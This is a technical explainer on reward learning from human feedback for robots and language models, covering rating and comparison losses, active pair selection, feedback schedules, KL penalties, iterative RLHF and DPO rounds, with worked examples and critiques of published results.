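Live feedback also arrives late. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, assumed that a key press refers to something that happened between 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier, with every delay in that range equally likely. They minimised a weighted squared error,

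loss = w × ( predicted feedback − actual feedback )²,

where w is the probability that the press refers to a given action. An action that lasted half a second, entirely inside the window, gets a weight of 0.5/3.8, or about 0.13. One that began 0.1 seconds before the press gets zero. Each press therefore becomes a weak judgment of several recent actions, and repeated presses gradually show which of them the person meant.

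The researchers applied this to the Atari game Bowling, using a neural network that took the screen image as input. They had already trained the image-processing part of the network without human feedback, so it had less to learn from the key presses. With 15 minutes of feedback, people trained policies that often scored higher than they did. This is a striking result for so little feedback, but Bowling suits the method because a person can quickly see whether a throw is going well.

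### Ratings as grades

The ratings "bad", "neutral" and "good" have an order, but they don't show how much better one is than another. White and colleagues treat these ratings as categories and fit the reward model in four steps.

1. The reward model adds up its step rewards to give each clip a total, with later steps counting slightly less. It then rescales the totals so that the lowest in the dataset is 0 and the highest is 1.
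2. The method divides the range from 0 to 1 into bands, one for each grade. It sets the boundaries so that each band contains as many clips as the rater gave that grade. If a rater calls 4 of 10 clips bad, 3 neutral and 3 good, the first boundary falls halfway between the fourth and fifth lowest totals.
3. A formula turns each clip's total into a probability for every grade. If x is the total and a band runs from a to b, the grade's probability is proportional to exp(−k(x − a)(x − b)), where k controls how sharply the probabilities change.
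4. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the grade that the rater actually chose, summed over all clips.

As an invented example, suppose the boundaries between three grades are 0.4 and 0.7, k is 30, and a clip has a total of 0.5. The formula gives "bad" a probability of 11%, "neutral" 87% and "good" 2%. If the rater said "good", the loss is large, and fitting raises the clip's total.

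Setting the boundaries from the data corrects for how generous or strict a rater is, since only the proportion of ratings at each grade matters. When a team pools ratings from several people, however, the same boundaries apply to everyone, so they no longer correct for differences in strictness between raters.

The loss also pulls clips with the same grade towards similar totals. The probability of a middle grade is highest near the centre of its band, while the probability of the top or bottom grade keeps rising to the end of the scale. If an excellent clip and a merely good one both earned the top grade, the loss is lowest when both have a total of 1. White and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may be less refined than one learned from comparisons, because it isn't trained to separate clips within a grade.

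### Ratings as an order

Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, proposed a method called R4 that uses only the order of the grades. It picks one clip at random from each grade, ranks the clips by their predicted totals and compares the ranks with the grades:

loss = (1/n) Σ ( predicted rank − grade )².

Here n is the number of grades, and both ranks and grades run from 0 to n − 1. In the paper's example, three clips have grades 1, 2 and 0, but the reward model ranks them 0, 2 and 1. The first and third ranks are each off by one, so the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67.

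Ordinary ranks stay the same while a reward changes slightly, then jump when two clips swap places, so they don't show which way to adjust the reward model. R4 instead uses "soft" ranks, which change smoothly with the rewards. It repeats the random draw 64 times for each update to get a steadier signal.

R4 has no boundaries to set, and two clips with the same grade can have very different totals. Raters can also add or merge grades during training. This is useful over repeated rounds because early outputs are mostly poor, and fine distinctions between bad clips later stop mattering.

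#### What the guarantee covers

The researchers prove that R4's loss is at its minimum for exactly those reward functions that place every clip above all clips with a lower grade. They call this set of solutions complete, because it leaves out no such function, and minimal, because it contains no others. The proof rests on three assumptions:

- The rater has a fixed reward function and assigns grades without error, so that each grade covers its own range of totals.
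- The reward model is able to represent that function.
- The sorting method gives exact ranks.

A second proof relaxes the last assumption. With four grades, it allows each soft rank to be off by up to about 0.41, as long as the method accepts any reward function whose loss is correspondingly small.

The guarantee is only that the loss is lowest when the order is right. Many reward functions produce the same order, and they may score unrated clips differently. The guarantee also doesn't cover whether training will find one of these functions or whether the policy will behave well.

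Real raters violate the first assumption, so the researchers also analysed ratings with errors. Squared error then fits the average grade each clip would receive. R4 can still recover the right order if better clips get higher grades on average, even when many individual ratings are wrong. In a test on a simulated pendulum, the researchers moved a share of the ratings by one grade, with up and down equally likely. R4 with 80% of the ratings altered did about as well as White and colleagues' loss with 10% altered. The test did not include a consistent bias in favour of bad clips, which would make the method fail.

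#### Results against comparisons

The main tests used six simulated robot tasks, with new feedback arriving as the policy trained. Kharyal and colleagues compared R4 with White and colleagues' method and with three methods that learn from comparisons. PEBBLE rescores the policy's past experience after each update of the reward model, SURF creates extra training examples from the existing comparisons, and QPA selects behaviour close to the current policy's for comparison. The table gives the average final score on each task's true reward.

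| Task | R4 | White and colleagues | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 737 | 77 | 246 | 367 | 627 |
| Walker, standing | 594 | 239 | 154 | 293 | 215 |
| Cheetah, running | 748 | 111 | 464 | 496 | 502 |
| Quadruped, walking | 501 | 438 | 107 | 142 | 59 |
| Quadruped, running | 451 | 467 | 215 | 120 | 63 |
| Humanoid, standing | 537 | 5 | 30 | 5 | 6 |

R4 finished ahead of all three comparison-based methods on every task, often by a wide margin. The paper reports that R4 learned significantly faster than all four alternatives on three of the six tasks, but its tables support this for only one, Humanoid, at the threshold the researchers set. The paper also seems to overstate the significance of some final scores. On the first task, R4 led QPA by 109 points, with standard deviations of 173 and 199. With five runs, a difference of that size could easily arise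 by chance. The published p-value of 0.005 was probably calculated by treating many episodes from the same run as independent.

The feedback in these tests was simulated, which may have favored ratings over comparisons. The simulated rater graded each clip exactly by its true reward, using up to 17 grades at the start of training. A choice among 16 grades can carry four bits of information, compared with one bit for a comparison, but people are unlikely to use so many grades consistently. However, the researchers counted one comparison as equal to one rating, which favored comparisons because they usually take longer.

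They also tested R4 with eight people, who each gave 100 usable ratings on one or both of two robot tasks. Participants chose their own scales of 4 to 12 grades. R4 again did better than White and colleagues' loss, with an average final score of 1,410 against 724 on Hopper. The results support R4 as a way of learning from ratings, but they don't show that human ratings work better than human comparisons, because nobody in this study gave comparisons.

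### Fitting one model to both

Comparisons and ratings can train the same reward model if each has its own formula for turning rewards into answers. The total loss is then

loss = comparison loss + λ × rating loss,

where λ sets how much the ratings count. Both parts adjust the same network, so an output's reward has to explain its wins and losses as well as its grades.

For the ratings, a natural choice is a logistic formula with a cut-off c:

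P(rated acceptable) = 1 / ( 1 + exp(c − r) ).

This puts ratings on the same scale as the Bradley–Terry model. In the original worked example, C had a reward of 0, B had 0.85 and A had 2.23. If raters call B acceptable half of the time, the cut-off is 0.85, and the model predicts that they will accept A 80% of the time and C 30%. The comparisons show how far apart the summaries are, and the ratings show which are good enough. A scale with more grades needs more cut-offs. A rater who has given enough ratings can have their own set, which accounts for how generous or strict they are.

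A simpler option is to convert each rater's ratings into comparisons. This needs no new formula, but it discards how highly each item was rated. It can also make the dataset look larger than it is, because ten ratings yield up to 45 comparisons.

Neither White and colleagues nor Kharyal and colleagues tested a combined loss, so the best value of λ is an open question. A practical way to choose it is to hold out some comparisons and some ratings and measure how well the model predicts each kind. If adding ratings makes the model worse at predicting comparisons at any weight, raters are probably judging different qualities in the two formats, as Bansal and colleagues' participants seem to have done. A single reward will then be a compromise between those qualities, and it may be better to fit two models and explicitly choose how much weight to give each.

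## Choosing which outputs to put to raters

A policy produces far more outputs than people can judge. Sixteen responses to one prompt make 120 possible pairs, so a thousand prompts make 120,000. The simplest method is to choose pairs at random. Active selection uses the current reward model to look for the pairs where a rater's judgment would improve the model most. This should save raters time, but in tests it has often failed to beat random choice.

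### Scoring a question before asking it

Random sampling needs no extra computation, and it shows raters outputs in proportion to how often the policy produces them. But many of the pairs are uninformative. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt asking whether a comment is positive or negative. A rater has nothing to decide between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", but a choice between "positive" and "Neutral." is useful.

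Several rules are meant to find the useful pairs. Entropy sampling picks the pairs for which the reward model's prediction is closest to 50%. Ensemble disagreement picks those on which several reward models differ most. Christiano and colleagues used ensemble disagreement. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, had each of their three reward models predict the winner, and sent raters the pairs whose predictions had the highest variance across the models.

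Two other rules come from robotics. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward functions that might be right as a region of space. Each answer removes part of that region, taking the most from functions under which that answer was unlikely. The paper's rule, volume removal, picks the question whose less helpful answer would remove the most. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) instead uses information gain, which is the expected drop in uncertainty about which reward function is right.

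To see how these rules differ, suppose three reward models are equally likely to be right, and each predicts the chance that a rater will prefer output A to output B.

| Pair | Predictions | Entropy of the average | Volume removed, at least | Variance | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All unsure | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 bit | 50% | 0 | 0 bits |
| In dispute | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 1 bit | 50% | 0.107 | 0.35 bits |
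| All confident | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.47 bits | 10% | 0 | 0 bits |

The formula for information gain is

gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction),

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty, in bits, about an answer with probability p. For the pair in dispute, the average prediction is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. The three separate entropies are 0.47, 1 and 0.47, with an average of 0.65, so the expected gain is 0.35 bits. If the rater chooses A, the chances that each model is right move from a third each to 7%, 33% and 60%.

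When all three models predict 0.5 for a pair, they all give each answer the same probability, so neither answer can favour one model over another. Entropy sampling and volume removal still score this pair as highly as the pair the models disagree on. Either answer removes half of the volume, but it removes the same share from every model. Bıyık and colleagues showed that, under the logistic answer model, asking a person to compare an output with itself always removes as much volume as any question can. Choosing questions by information gain avoids this problem and also favours questions that people find easy, because a guess reveals little.

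Choosing by variance gives the right pair in the table, but variance is only a rough substitute for information gain. Predictions of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 have a higher variance than 0.01, 0.01 and 0.31 (0.027 against 0.020), but an answer provides only 0.08 bits in the first case and 0.15 in the second. The second answer provides more because a surprising result is strong evidence against a model that was almost certain. Careless raters reduce the information gain for every pair. If a rater answers at random 10% of the time, the gain for the pair in dispute falls from 0.35 to 0.28 bits.

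None of these scores can reveal an error that all the reward models share. They also don't measure whether a rater's answer will matter, since it may concern only outputs that the policy will never produce. Christiano and colleagues thought the ideal rule would measure how much an answer would help improve the policy, but left this for later work.

### Choosing a varied batch

Raters usually answer a batch of questions before anyone refits the reward model, and the highest-scoring questions are often alike. If the reward models disagree about summaries with bullet points, the top 50 pairs may all test bullet points, and after the first few answers the rest will add little information.

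*Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compares eight ways of choosing a batch of outputs for raters. They include BatchBALD, which estimates the information gain of the batch as a whole, and the coreset method, which looks for a small set that would train nearly the same model as all of the data. The paper's own method adapts D-optimal design, a classical method for planning experiments.

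D-optimal design treats the reward as a weighted sum of features, which the researchers took from the last layer of the reward model. If d is the difference between two outputs' features and p is the predicted chance that one beats the other, the pair's information about the weights is the matrix

p(1 − p) d dᵀ.

The method adds up these matrices and looks for the batch whose total has the largest determinant. The factor p(1 − p) favours pairs with nearly even odds, since it falls from 0.25 at 50% to 0.09 at 90%. The determinant favours batches whose pairs differ in different features. In a made-up example with two features, length and accuracy, a batch has two pairs with p = 0.5, and each pair differs by one unit in a single feature. If both pairs differ in length, the determinant is 0, because the raters' answers give no information about the weight on accuracy. If one pair differs in length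 and the other in accuracy, the determinant is 0.0625.

Shen and colleagues tested the methods on two datasets of conversations, with responses from three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. They used existing reward models in place of raters. Two versions of D-optimal design produced the reward models that ranked new responses most accurately, and also gave the steadiest results. Batch sizes ranged from 125 to 1,000 comparisons. Both versions did better with smaller batches, while the other methods showed no clear trend. The researchers measured only the quality of the reward model and did not train a policy on it.

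Researchers still disagree about the best selection rule. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) argues that classical designs such as D-optimality don't suit the structure of preference data, and reports that its own algorithms need fewer labels. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) got its best results on small budgets by combining an estimate of information gain with Swiss-tournament pairing, which matches players with similar records.

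### Results on robots and games

Christiano and colleagues used simulated raters to compare selecting clips by disagreement with selecting them at random, averaging five runs per robotics task and three per Atari game. Selecting by disagreement made performance worse on some tasks. They called this selection method a crude approximation. The result can't be due to raters finding high-disagreement clips confusing, since the raters were simulated, but such clips might confuse human raters.

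Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) used a similar setup in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, but went back to choosing clips uniformly at random because ensemble disagreement had not improved on random choice and slowed down updates to the reward model. They mention this only briefly, so it is weaker evidence than a full experiment, but it supports the same conclusion. They also note that a policy that explores poorly produces clips with little variety, which limits what people can teach it. A better selection rule can't fix this, because it can only choose from clips the policy has produced.

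### Results on language models

The most direct recent test also favours random choice. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random and active selection, with the same number of labels for each, by training policies with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. The active method first chose the prompts on which the policy was least certain what to write, then the pairs of responses with the largest gap in the reward implied by the policy.

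When the language model GPT-5-mini judged harmlessness, random selection gave a higher win rate over the starting policy than active selection for all three small models tested: 85.5% against 78.5%, 85.1% against 66.4%, and 68.5% against 65.1%. With a strong open reward model as the judge, the differences were mostly small. Active selection did help in one case, where a weak reward model judged Gemma-2B's responses. Some of the random runs collapsed, and scores on general ability tests fell by 12.4 points on average, compared with 0.4 for active selection. Each figure averages only three runs.

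Active selection also took about 181 seconds per cycle of querying and training, compared with 9 for random selection. *ActiveDPO* (2025) argues that good human labels usually cost far more than the extra computing. If so, a method that saved many labels could be worth using even if it took twenty times as much computing time, but the method Oh and colleagues tested did not reliably save any.

Asghari and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, report the largest gains. They had a 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy generate 16 responses to each prompt, then used an ensemble of 100 small networks on top of the reward model to select the pair with the highest variance in predicted preference. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, their system matched one trained on 200,000.

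Much of this tenfold gain may come from updating the policy during collection rather than from selection. The system that needed 200,000 comparisons collected all of them from the starting policy. A version that updated the policy continually but chose two of the 16 responses at random already did much better. Selection improved on it further, so the study supports active selection, but the tenfold figure combines both changes. The study's projection of a thousandfold gain at a million comparisons extends its curves well beyond the data.

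The best pairs also depend on what the team will train on them. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) took responses from 30 language models and used different rules to choose one pair per prompt for a language model to judge. They separately trained a reward model and a DPO policy on each resulting dataset. The table shows the gains over the starting model, on scales from 0 to 1.

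| Rule for choosing the pair | Policy, average of four benchmarks | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Greatest uncertainty (InfoMax) | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Largest gap in quality that seems plausible (DeltaUCB) | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Highest and lowest of randomly drawn plausible rewards (DRTS) | +0.127 | +0.312 |

Choosing the most uncertain pairs produced a worse policy than choosing pairs at random. It produced a slightly better reward model, but the researchers treat differences below 0.02 on the reward model benchmark as noise. Pairs with a large gap in quality worked best for both. The researchers suggest that such pairs give the policy a clearer signal of what to do and what to avoid. A policy trained on 5,000 to 10,000 of them did better than one trained on 60,000 random pairs. When the researchers replaced DPO with two other training algorithms, random selection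 became much more competitive, but only with large datasets.

Oh and colleagues also favoured large gaps but found no consistent benefit. One likely reason is that all their responses came from a single policy, while Melikidze and colleagues could pair a strong model's response with a weak one's. In a training loop, both outputs usually come from the current policy, so Oh and colleagues' results are probably the better guide.

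All three of these studies used machine judges. People may take longer to judge a disputed pair, so two selection methods that use the same number of comparisons may take different amounts of human time. Random pairs from the current policy are a sensible default until a test with human raters shows otherwise, and discarding nearly identical pairs is an easy improvement. Active selection is most worth trying when raters are scarce experts and the candidate outputs vary widely.

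### How many questions to ask, and when

A team also has to spread its questions over training. The reward model needs enough answers at the start to point the policy in the right direction, and more answers later as the policy's behaviour changes. Christiano and colleagues collected a first set of comparisons from an untrained policy, which was 25% of the total for the robots and 500 comparisons for the Atari games. They then reduced the rate roughly in proportion to

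c / (T + c),

where T is the amount of training so far, in frames, and c is 2 million for the robots and 5 million for the games. The rate has halved by the time T reaches c. Once T is much larger than c, the rate falls in inverse proportion to training time, so that doubling the time halves the rate.

Ibarz and colleagues used the same formula with c at 5 million steps. Their full schedule had 500 comparisons at the start and 6,300 more over 50 million steps. The formula puts about 1,800 of those 6,300 in the first tenth of training and about 250 in the last tenth, while a steady rate would put 630 in each. Human raters can't follow such a curve exactly. Ibarz and colleagues, for example, collected their answers in batches about every six hours.

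Neither group tested its schedule against a steady rate. The schedule relies on the policy changing most at the beginning, which is often true but not guaranteed. If the policy develops a new kind of behaviour late in training, few questions are left to ask raters about it. Holding some back would be a reasonable precaution.

### Why selected pairs can't measure quality

Active selection changes which outputs raters see, so their answers are no longer representative of the policy's typical outputs. Suppose a team compares a new policy with the old one on 1,000 prompts (invented numbers). Raters would prefer the new policy's output 80% of the time on 900 ordinary prompts, and 50% of the time on the other 100, where the reward models disagree. The new policy's win rate across all 1,000 prompts is therefore 77%. If the selection rule picks 80 prompts where the models disagree and 20 ordinary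 ones, the expected win rate in the collected data is 56%.

The win rate can also change between rounds even if the policy hasn't. If the next selection contains 40 disputed prompts and 60 ordinary ones, the win rate rises to 68%. The selection also affects other statistics. Raters will probably agree less on pairs chosen for being close, and the reward model's accuracy on disputed pairs will understate its accuracy on ordinary ones.

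The direction of the skew depends on the selection rule. Melikidze and colleagues found that their two gap-seeking rules paired good responses with much weaker ones, while two rules designed to find the best responses often paired two strong ones. Although the prompts and available responses were the same, the datasets would give very different impressions of how good the responses were.

Reweighting can correct the skew if every prompt had a known chance of selection above zero. In the example, suppose the team drew the 20 ordinary prompts at random from the 900 and the 80 disputed ones at random from the 100. Each ordinary answer then represents 45 prompts and each disputed answer 1.25, which brings the estimate back to 77%. A rule that always takes the highest-scoring pairs gives the others no chance of selection, so no weights can recover the missing answers. A team that uses such a rule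 needs a separate random sample to measure quality.

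## Retraining the reward model and the policy in each round

The main decisions in retraining are how often to refit the reward model and how much to let the policy change before asking raters again. Simulated-robot projects have refitted the reward model ten or more times in one training run. The best-documented language model projects moved from near-continuous updates to rounds of about a week.

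### Rescoring old experience in control tasks

To cope with a changing reward, Christiano and colleagues used learning algorithms that train on the current policy's recent behaviour and then discard it, which requires a lot of experience. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) kept all of the policy's experience and reused it throughout training. Its procedure for two simulated robots, Walker and Cheetah, with a budget of 1,400 comparisons, was as follows.

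1. The policy explores for 10,000 steps with no human feedback. It earns a reward for reaching situations far from those it has already stored, measured as the logarithm of the distance to a near neighbour.
2. A rater makes 140 comparisons of clips that are 50 steps long.
3. An ensemble of three reward models trains on all of the comparisons so far.
4. The new reward model rescores every stored step.
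5. The policy acts for another 20,000 steps, or about 20 episodes, while training on old and new experience together. The procedure then returns to step 2.

The budget lasts for ten rounds. For a four-legged robot, Quadruped, the researchers spread the same budget over 20 rounds of 70 comparisons.

The first step, exploration, makes the first comparisons more informative. An untrained policy acts at random, and it is hard to say which of two clips of random twitching is better. Exploring first gives raters more varied and coherent movements to compare.

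Step 4 matters because stored experience includes the reward each action earned at the time. Suppose the first reward model gives a clumsy lunge 0.8, and the second, trained on more comparisons, gives it −0.2. The stored experience contains 300 lunges with the old reward and 100 with the new one. The learning algorithm fits its estimates by squared error, so it values a lunge at the average, 0.55, and the policy keeps lunging even though the current reward model scores it below zero. The error also spreads to the estimated values of earlier actions, because the algorithm values an action partly by what usually follows it. Rescoring sets all 400 lunges to −0.2 and requires no work from raters.

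With 1,400 comparisons, PEBBLE performed as well as the same learning algorithm trained on the true reward in all three walking and running tasks. An updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method did not match its own learning algorithm trained on the true reward, even with 2,100 comparisons. PEBBLE also did better than this method on six tasks with a robot arm. All these results are averages over ten runs.

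The two methods use different learning algorithms, so the gap between them doesn't measure the value of rescoring. In a separate test of rescoring on Quadruped, it improved performance considerably, and exploring first improved it further.

In these tests, a script made the comparisons using the true reward. Some of the arm tasks allowed up to 50,000 comparisons, in batches of 128. A person would need 42 to 69 hours to make 50,000 comparisons at the three to five seconds each that Christiano and colleagues measured. The researchers also acted as raters in a few small tests that each took an hour or less. They taught a one-legged robot a backflip with 50 comparisons, while Christiano and colleagues had used 900 for a similar task. The evidence for both backflips is video, so it isn't clear that they were equally good.

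### The KL-penalised objective

A language model starts out able to write fluent text, and training on a reward model alone can destroy that ability. The KL penalty that Ziegler and colleagues used helps to preserve it, as well as limiting how far the policy drifts. The full reward is

R(y) = r(y) − β log ( π(y) / π₀(y) ).

Here r(y) is the reward model's score for output y, π is the policy being trained, and π₀ is the starting model. Averaged over the policy's outputs, the penalty equals β times the KL divergence.

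The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp( r(y)/β ).

Suppose the starting model writes a plain summary 90% of the time and a detailed one 10% of the time, and the reward model scores the detailed one a point higher. With β at 1, the best policy writes the detailed summary 23% of the time. The share rises to 45% with β at 0.5 and to over 99.9% with β at 0.1.

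Ziegler and colleagues fixed β at 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts and 0.1 for summaries of news articles. For the story tasks, they adjusted β during training to hold the divergence near 10 nats for cheerful text and 6 for descriptive text, because runs with the same β could drift by quite different amounts. Each adjustment was small; for example, if the divergence reached 15 nats against a target of 10, β rose by 2%.

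The penalty keeps the policy's text close to natural language but doesn't measure whether the text is good. In one run, a bug reversed the sign of the reward, but training still kept the text natural. Raters were instructed to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the policy learned to write fluent, sexually explicit continuations of every prompt.

Over several rounds, the penalty limits the total drift if π₀ is always the original model, but the drift accumulates if each round uses the previous round's policy as π₀. In the second case, with β at 1 and the same reward model each time, the share of detailed summaries in the example would go from 10% to 23%, then 45%, then 69%. Three such rounds have the same effect as one round with β at 1/3.

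### From continuous updates to weekly batches

Ziegler and colleagues' online version was close to continuous. For summaries it used up to 60,000 judgments.

1. Raters judge a first set of outputs from the starting model, and the researchers fit a reward model to them.
2. The policy starts training, with 2 million outputs planned in total. Raters meanwhile judge samples from the current policy. At least 1,000 requests are always waiting for them.
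3. The researchers refit the reward model 19 more times, at equal steps in the number of judgments. Each time, they start again from the original language model and go once through all the judgments so far.
4. If judgments fall behind schedule, the policy pauses until raters catch up.

The schedule put more questions early in training. If n is the number of outputs so far and N is the planned total, the share of the additional judgments due by that point is

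1 − (1 − n/N)²,

so half of them arrive in the first 29% of training.

The gain over collecting all the data at the start is less certain than the 71% win rate on Reddit posts suggests. That figure comes from the paper's introduction, but its results table gives 64% for Reddit posts and 65% for news articles. The researchers warn that training runs varied considerably and that they lacked the resources to repeat them. More recent experiments by Asghari and colleagues, which used a machine judge, point the same way.

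The researchers nonetheless decided against continuous collection. The three processes depended on one another, so a bug in any of them could break the whole run. Quality control suffered more, because by the time the labelling company identified a careless rater, that person's answers might already have been used to train the reward model. The finished policy copied whole sentences from its source in 71% of cases for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles, and the researchers suspect that some raters were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy. Instead of continuous collection, the researchers recommended collecting data in separate batches, with the reward model frozen while the policy trains and more time to check raters' work between rounds.

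Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic retrained the reward model and the policy about once a week in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022).

1. Raters hold conversations with the best current policy and choose the better of two responses at each turn.
2. The researchers mix the new comparisons with the existing ones and train new reward models.
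3. They train new policies on those reward models.
4. The best new policy goes to the raters, and the cycle repeats.

Weekly rounds over about five weeks produced some 22,000 comparisons for helpfulness. The researchers already had about 44,000 from earlier models and 52,000 from a policy that used best-of-n sampling. They wanted the extra rounds because their reward models had been trained on few very good responses and were least reliable at scoring them. In a controlled test, they trained one policy on the first 44,000 comparisons and another on an equal number drawn evenly from all three sources. Raters clearly preferred the second. The test is better evidence for repeated collection than most because both policies used the same amount of data, although some of the newer data came from best-of-n sampling rather than the weekly rounds.

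Meta's *Llama 2*, from 2023, describes the same approach on a larger scale, with about 1.4 million comparisons.

1. Raters write a prompt, compare two responses from different versions of the model and say how much better the chosen one is. Their answers arrive in weekly batches.
2. As comparisons accumulate, the team trains new reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety.
3. The team uses them to train the next version of the policy. For the first four versions, it sampled several responses to each prompt and trained the policy to imitate the highest-scoring one. For the fifth, it added reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.
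4. The latest policy supplies responses for the next batch.

Meta's researchers found that a reward model quickly loses accuracy when the policy's outputs change, so they gathered new comparisons before each new version. When they trained the third version only on samples from the second, it got worse at some tasks, such as writing rhymes, so they brought back good samples from earlier versions. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi later tested more systematically what to keep from old rounds. The model improved steadily over the five versions, but the improvement can't be credited to repetition alone because the amount of data and the training method also changed.

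### Training the policy directly on comparisons

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, rearranges the formula for the best policy to find the reward that a given policy implies:

r(y) = β log ( π(y) / π₀(y) ) + a constant.

The constant is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels out when two responses are compared. Putting the implied reward into the Bradley–Terry model gives a loss for each comparison that depends only on the two policies:

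loss = −log σ( β log ( π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺) ) − β log ( π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻) ) ),

where y⁺ is the chosen response, y⁻ is the rejected one and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). Suppose training has doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one. The ratio between them has grown by a factor of four. With β at 1, the policy now implies an 80% chance that a rater would choose y⁺. With β at 0.1 it implies only 53%, so the policy has to move much further to fit the same answers.

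In repeated rounds, the procedure has four steps.

1. The current policy writes several responses to each prompt.
2. People or a machine judge them, and the team keeps a better and a worse response as a pair.
3. The team trains the policy on the pairs with the DPO loss.
4. The new policy writes the responses for the next round.

Meta used this approach with human comparisons for Llama 3 in 2024. It ran six rounds, each combining DPO with ordinary training on good examples. It relied mainly on recent comparisons of outputs from its best models so far.

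In research experiments, another model often supplies the labels. In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write 10 or 5 responses per prompt, depending on the prompt set. An existing reward model, Armo, scored the responses, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones formed the pair. Rashidinejad and Tian then compared DPO with their own method, POWER, and with POWER-DL, a version of POWER with adjustable labels. The table gives the length-corrected win rate against GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic benchmark.

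| Policy | HelpSteer2 prompts, 10 responses each | UltraFeedback prompts, 5 responses each |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 33.4% | 33.4% |
| DPO | 40.9% | 44.2% |
| POWER | 43.5% | 46.9% |
| POWER-DL | 47.2% | 49.0% |

These gains come from a single pass, with no human judgments of the new responses. The paper says POWER-DL consistently beats other methods, but its results include exceptions. With the HelpSteer2 prompts, the χPO method scored 35.8% on Arena-Hard, another benchmark, while POWER-DL scored 34.8%.

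The paper's theory describes two errors that matter for repeated rounds. Training can make a poor response much more likely if it appears in very few comparisons and wins one by chance. It can also make a good response less likely if that response appears rarely and loses by chance. Such chance results are common, since under the Bradley–Terry model a response whose reward is one point lower still wins 27% of the time. For problems with three possible responses, Rashidinejad and Tian construct cases in which DPO does substantially worse than the best available policy at least about 10% of the time, however strong the KL penalty.

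New comparisons should correct the reward model more easily when it overrates a poor response than when it underrates a good one. If the policy starts to favour a poor response, it will produce that response often, and judges in the next round will have many chances to reject it. But they will rarely see a good response that the policy has mostly stopped producing. Including some outputs from earlier policies in each new batch gives judges another chance to see such responses.

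POWER-DL reduces both errors without new comparisons. It protects against the first by adding a term that rewards imitating chosen responses. It reduces the second by gradually changing the labels on rarely compared pairs so that those pairs stop moving the policy away from its starting preferences.

### Why the implied reward generalises less well

A DPO policy can also serve as a reward model, since its probabilities imply a score for any response. Teams could use these scores to choose or label pairs for the next round. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared such implied rewards with separate reward models. Both kinds started from the same language models and trained on the same comparisons with the same loss. They differed only in how they computed the score. A separate reward model uses the network's internal representation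 of the response, while an implied reward depends on the probability of each word.

The researchers trained both kinds on six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and measured how often each ranked the better of two new responses higher. Guessing would score 50%.

| Training data | Test | Separate reward model | Implied reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New responses of the same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
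| General chat | Paraphrases and translations | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | New responses of the same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | A different set of maths problems | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Implied rewards did worse when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same. The clearest evidence comes from a smaller experiment in which researchers trained models to prefer responses that agreed with a statement over ones that disagreed, using four fixed wordings of each. On paraphrases, separate reward models always preferred the agreeing response, while implied rewards preferred it only about 2% of the time.

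This happens because different wordings compete for probability. Raising the chance that a response opens with "Yes" lowers the chance that it opens with "Absolutely", although both mean the same thing. Scores from a separate reward model don't compete in this way, and because responses with similar meanings tend to have similar internal representations, their scores rise together. The researchers derived this effect mathematically, assuming the internal representations stay fixed, and then found the same pattern when they trained the whole network.

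They also tested whether implied rewards are worse because the policy has to learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. The task was to recognise a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. Implied rewards picked the correct route 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than separate reward models, even though the same policies never produced a correct route.

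Razin and colleagues found that the reward implied by a DPO policy ranks responses badly when they are familiar answers in different words. New responses in a loop are often of this kind, which is a reason to be careful about letting a DPO policy label its own next round. The results are weaker evidence against DPO itself, because they measure how well each model ranks responses, and a policy that ranks paraphrases badly may still write good answers. New labels from people or a separate judge in each round also reduce how far the implied reward has to generalise. On maths and code, implied rewards trained on chat did better than explicit reward models.

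### Who supplies the judgments now

Since 2025, language model developers have used automatic checks wherever a task allows them. For DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, the developers rewarded correct answers to maths and programming problems, which software can verify. They avoided a learned reward model at this stage because policies could exploit it and retraining it would take extra computing and complicate the process. An automatic check can stay fixed while the policy changes, which removes the main reason to retrain a reward model in each round.

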